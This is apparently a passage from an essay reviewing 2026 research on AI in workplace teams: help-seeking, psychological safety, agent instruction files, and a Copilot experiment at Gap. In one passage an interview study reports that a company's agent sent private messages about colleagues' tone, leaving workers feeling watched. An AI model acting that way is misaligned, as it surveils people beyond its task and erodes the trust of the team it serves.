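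*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) examined this more systematically by asking 248 workers to judge 2,444 descriptions of work done with or without AI. Participants were less inclined to ask colleagues for help when the work involved AI, especially in brainstorming, but the drop was smaller if colleagues could see how the AI was being used. The study measured what people said they would do in imagined situations. A survey of 152 software professionals, *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), suggests that AI can complement conversations with colleagues instead of replacing them. The obvious test would be to count messages between colleagues over several months in teams with and without AI, but no study here did this. Less talk may also be harmless if the lost conversations were mostly about things the AI could answer.

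Yan and colleagues measured psychological safety in groups with an AI, but after only ten minutes of chat. The evidence over months is limited to interviews. Some people working with the company's agent felt watched, and one felt a need to be "super positive all the time" because it had sent private messages about colleagues' tone. Others moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent. A team that talks freely elsewhere may feel as safe as before, but the agent can't help with the conversations where it might have been most useful.

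Finally, a gain could grow as a team learns what to ask the AI for and when to ignore it. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that software teams that wrote shared instruction files for their coding agents lost less code quality after adopting the agents. The study is observational, however, and teams careful enough to write such files may also review code more carefully.

Telling people how to work with an AI doesn't guarantee an improvement. Sankaran and Banerjee describe a field experiment by Farach and colleagues with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Pairs in one condition talked a task through and then had Copilot draft a document from the transcript. These pairs were less likely to finish a document, and their documents scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale. Differences in timing and dropout make the cause uncertain, and people might have improved with practice.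 Repeating the exercise weekly for a few months, alongside pairs who could use Copilot however they liked, would show whether the worse results came from the procedure itself or from people being new to it.
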